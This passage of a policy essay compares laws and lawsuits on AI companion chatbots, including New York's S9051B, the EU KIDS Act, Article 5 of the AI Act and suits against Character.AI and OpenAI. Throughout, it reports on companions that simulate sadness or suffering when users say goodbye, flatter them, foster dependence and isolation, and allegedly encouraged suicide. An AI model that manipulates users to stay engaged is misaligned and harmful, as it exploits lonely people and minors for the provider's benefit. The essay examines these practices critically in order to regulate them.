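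According to Tobey and colleagues, most of these laws protect only users who the provider knows or should know are under 18. A company that avoids learning its users' ages therefore faces less legal risk. Colorado closes this gap by requiring providers to estimate age using commercially reasonable methods, and Georgia requires the same where the risk of access to sexually explicit features justifies it.

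New York went much further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) restricts twelve categories of features and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Subject | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; imply a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
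| Emotional pressure | Present outputs as its "personal opinions or emotional appeals"; flatter the user; raise the user's emotions without being asked |
| Memory | Use health or personal information learned more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy about the chats, self-isolation, or not seeking help from suitable adults or professionals |
| Engagement | Optimise engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails |
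| Dangerous content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; produce sexually explicit material |
| Later additions | Simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation |

None of the twelve categories mentions goodbyes, guilt or dependence. However, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo on the bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user casts them aside, making the user feel guilty enough to stay. Two of the categories cover a companion's claim that it will suffer if the user leaves, because the claim is an emotional appeal and suggests that the companion has human emotions.

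It is harder to restrict by law a companion that says it has one more thing to mention before the user goes, because it need not claim any feelings or appeal to the user's. In the experiments on farewells, this tactic kept people longest. The engagement category doesn't help much either, because it restricts only optimisation that overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could still select replies for conversation length, as Chai did, if the replies stayed within whatever guardrails it had set.

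S9051B covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not it is sold as a companion. It exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they cannot discuss anything else. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 minors in New York each get 20 replies a day from a chatbot, and that one reply in 100,000 is an emotional appeal. If a court counts each of the resulting 20 daily appeals as a violation, penalties could reach $500,000 a day. The largest fine under China's Measures is about $30,000.

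California's approach is more procedural. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa points out that this law, SB 1119, generally requires reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, whereas New York gives companies no comparable process to cite in their defence. New York's approach is tougher on a company whose careful paperwork hides a bad product, and also on one whose good product misbehaves once.

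### The KIDS Act proposal and Article 5 of the AI Act

On September 17, 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a regulation on children's use of social media, games and chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

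Article 14 would apply to both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies." In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) considers this the proposal's hardest test to apply. He notes that the test doesn't ban emotional engagement as such. A child may confide in a companion every evening without obvious harm, but problems begin when the companion acts upset when the child says goodbye, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people.

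The word "likely" makes this test easier to meet than most, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the company wanted dependence or that any particular child had suffered. But the regulator would still have to predict dependence, which the proposal leaves vague, and the same companion may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently. Roeingh also observes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. A company could therefore keep rewarding a model for longer conversations unless someone showed that the resulting behaviour was likely to make children dependent.

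The proposal is more definite about memory. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety required it. The exception addresses a problem in New York's law, S9051B. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that Brinsa cites, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law might bar the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. The evidence for restricting memory is thin, since memory made almost no difference to attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

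Chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games could not turn on automatically or appear prominently, and minors would need an easy way to opt out. All these duties would apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act would supervise compliance.

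The AI Act already gives adults some protection. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For manipulation, the system must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

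These conditions exclude most of the conduct that researchers have recorded. A plea that keeps someone talking for another 26 seconds distorts behaviour slightly but does no significant harm. A companion that gradually talked a widower out of seeing his children might do enough harm, but someone would have to show that its replies caused the estrangement. Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a regulator would have to argue that it amounted to a "specific social situation."

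Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so, which makes it easier to apply when a chatbot's clinging emerges unplanned from training. The word "purposefully" in the article makes it harder to apply in the same situation. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report that the European consumer organisation produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, concludes that Article 5 has limited use against AI companions, partly because it is uncertain which practices count as manipulative.

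Negreiro and Anaç (2026), researchers at the European Parliament, note that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions, though its data protection law may apply. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's provider €5 million under that law in 2025 for its handling of data and lack of age checks, not for making users emotionally attached.

Britain's plans are more limited on this point. The government wants to keep children away from chatbot features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction," according to the law firm CMS, and has said wider measures will follow. Critics object that the restriction could miss companion apps that have no sexual content but make people emotionally dependent.

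### Testing for a harm that takes months

Under the KIDS Act, providers would have to assess risks before launch, when no user has had time to become dependent. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. A reviewer who checked these messages one at a time would approve them all because each looks harmless.

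Before launch, a provider could at least test for behaviour that makes dependence more likely. Simulated users could each return for several hundred conversations, sometimes mentioning new friends, saying goodbye, skipping a week or asking for help using the app less. Reviewers would then read how the companion behaved in the sixth month as well as on the first day. This test would reveal a companion that became possessive over time, but it couldn't show how a real child would feel about that companion.

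Finding that out requires real users and a comparison group. After launch, the provider could randomly withhold a doubtful feature, such as messages saying that the companion misses the user, from half of the users who would otherwise get it. Some months later, it would ask both groups about loneliness, time with friends and failed attempts to use the companion less. It should also follow users who leave, since harm from separation appears only after they stop using the companion.

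Such a trial needs many people because the average effects are probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Detecting an effect of that size takes roughly 1,570 people per group, or about 2,350 if a third drop out. If a feature raised the share of users with serious dependence from 1% to 1.5%, a provider would need about 7,700 people in each group to detect it.

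Large companies already run A/B tests of this size to measure retention, so they can't easily claim that such tests are impossible. A new app with 3,000 users could not run one, so the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring after launch. But a small enterprise in the EU must have fewer than 50 employees, and a companion app with very few employees can reach many users. An exemption based on the number of users would fit the risk better.

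If a provider has good reason to think a feature harms children, it should remove the feature, and testing it on them would be wrong. If the provider genuinely doesn't know, a trial that withholds the feature from half of users exposes fewer children than the normal practice of giving it to everyone.

Companies would also be assessing themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposal but asks for independently verified protections. California's audit requirement is a step toward this, although an auditor who reviews only a company's risk assessment would learn little about how its users were doing.

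### Lawsuits over design

Courts can address designs that no statute lists, but usually only after someone has been hurt. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on its characters and that the company had failed to warn of the danger.

In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the design was defective or whether it contributed to the deaths.

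In a design case, many American courts ask whether a reasonable, safer alternative existed. Knox and colleagues make a similar comparison with a more responsibly designed companion. For farewells, the evidence that a safer alternative exists is fairly good, since none of Flourish's replies to 200 goodbyes were manipulative. Causation is much harder to prove, because a family has to show that the design contributed to a particular death, when the person may have turned to the app because he was already in distress.

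OpenAI faces similar claims from families. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide, and Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes other suits alleging that the chatbot's design directly contributed to suicides. In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI. Levy reports that the states accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

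A state can win a deception claim by showing that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was, without proving how any user came to depend on it. This may make the suits easier to win, but a victory would not settle whether a company may design for attachment if it is honest about the risks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has asked more directly about design. On September 11, 2025, it ordered seven companies that offer chatbots, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how their products affect children and what they do to limit the harm, according to the law firm Akin (2025). The FTC also asked how the companies earn money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. It issued the orders under its power to gather information for a study, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking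 the law. The answers could show whether anyone at these companies knew that a companion's needy replies were keeping users there, which cannot be learned from the replies alone.

### One goodbye under several laws

Suppose a 40-year-old woman tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will suffer if she leaves. She doesn't want to hurt it, so she stays for another ten minutes.

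| Law | Adult who hasn't proved her age | Adult who has proved her age | Known minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law and California's SB 243 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Washington's HB 2225, from 2027 | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
| New York's S9051B, from 2027 | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| EU KIDS Act, if adopted | Probably banned | Allowed | Probably banned |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Banned only if significant harm is likely | The same | The same |

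Under S9051B, a provider may offer the restricted features only to users whose age it has checked and who are not known minors. Until a 40-year-old woman proves her age, the companion may not claim that it will suffer if she leaves. Once she has done so, perhaps to get a companion with opinions, it may plead with her to stay every night. A provider that wants to keep its manipulative farewells can therefore add an age check and change nothing else for adults.

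General consumer law still applies when a companion chatbot pressures a customer to stay as she says goodbye, but nobody seems to have tested it on such a case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, and a chatbot's claim that it will suffer if she leaves is probably false. The FTC would also have to argue that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and affect her decision to stay. It can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid. The company would reply that the customer lost only ten minutes and could have avoided that by closing the app.

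In the EU, a consumer might have a stronger claim under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive than under Article 5 of the AI Act, because the directive doesn't require significant harm. It bans aggressive practices that use undue influence to impair a consumer's freedom of choice, and under the Commission's guidance it covers decisions to keep using a service. The Commission has also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, welcomed in November 2026. Before the proposal was published, Galissaire expected it to address many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act.

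China's exit rule may protect a user of any age when a chatbot pleads with her to stay, if a regulator treats her goodbye as a request to leave. The duty of loyalty that Richards and Hartzog propose would support a similar legal case for protecting her in the West, because the plea benefits the company and harms her.

It is not clear why a user's protection should depend on age. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional and relational harms among both adults and minors, but only limited scientific evidence on how minors use chatbots. It also concluded that the distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy. Children may well be more susceptible, which justifies stricter rules for them but doesn't explain why adults should have none.

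### Objections to the new laws

Free speech is the most serious legal objection to companion chatbot laws in the United States. Courts generally require a law that restricts speech because of its content to serve a compelling interest and to go no further than necessary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors on this basis. A bill before Congress, S.3062, calls protecting children from chatbots that simulate human interaction "a compelling governmental interest," but judges could disagree, and the law would still have to be narrow.

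Parts of S9051B look vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Its ban on outputs framed as personal opinions could stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two films it prefers, and it is hard to see what harm that prevents. The rule against claims of human emotion is easier to defend when a company uses such a claim to keep a customer, because the First Amendment gives misleading commercial speech little protection. However, it is unsettled whether a companion's conversation counts as commercial speech. If a court struck down the ban on opinions, the law's severability clause would preserve the rest.

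Critics also say that companies can't tell what S9051B forbids. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery. The law covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point," so one bad reply might be a violation. The attorney general can reduce the uncertainty by issuing rules, but a clearer statute would have been better. Washington's list is a good model, since it is much easier for an engineer to test whether a companion expresses distress when someone tries to delete an account than to test whether it flatters.

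Business groups fear that minors will lose useful tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposes an earlier version of the bill, argues that it "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. That overstates the effect, because a tutoring chatbot can explain fractions without claiming to be proud or lonely. But the exemption for research and technical tools covers only those that cannot discuss anything else, and few products built on general models can guarantee that. The memory rule could also be a nuisance if a pupil's trouble with fractions counts as a personal matter, because the chatbot would have to forget it by the next lesson.

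Age checks affect adults as well as minors, because a company that offers adults an unrestricted chatbot has to find out which users are adults. Some users may not want their identity linked to a record of their most private conversations. S9051B reduces this risk by requiring the company to delete age data immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions. The company must also offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. These precautions are sensible, but users have to trust the company to follow them.

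*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, favors starting with parental controls, which allow for differences between families. A parent may reasonably decide that a shy 16-year-old benefits from a warm chatbot. But parents can only manage what they know about. In a survey of French families described in Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026), 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with AI.

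Parental controls also don't change how the companion behaves. Among the French teenagers who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire rightly warns that this isn't evidence of addiction, but it does suggest that some teenagers want help leaving, which a companion could give by accepting their goodbyes. A rule requiring every companion to do this for users of all ages would not depend on parents or age checks.
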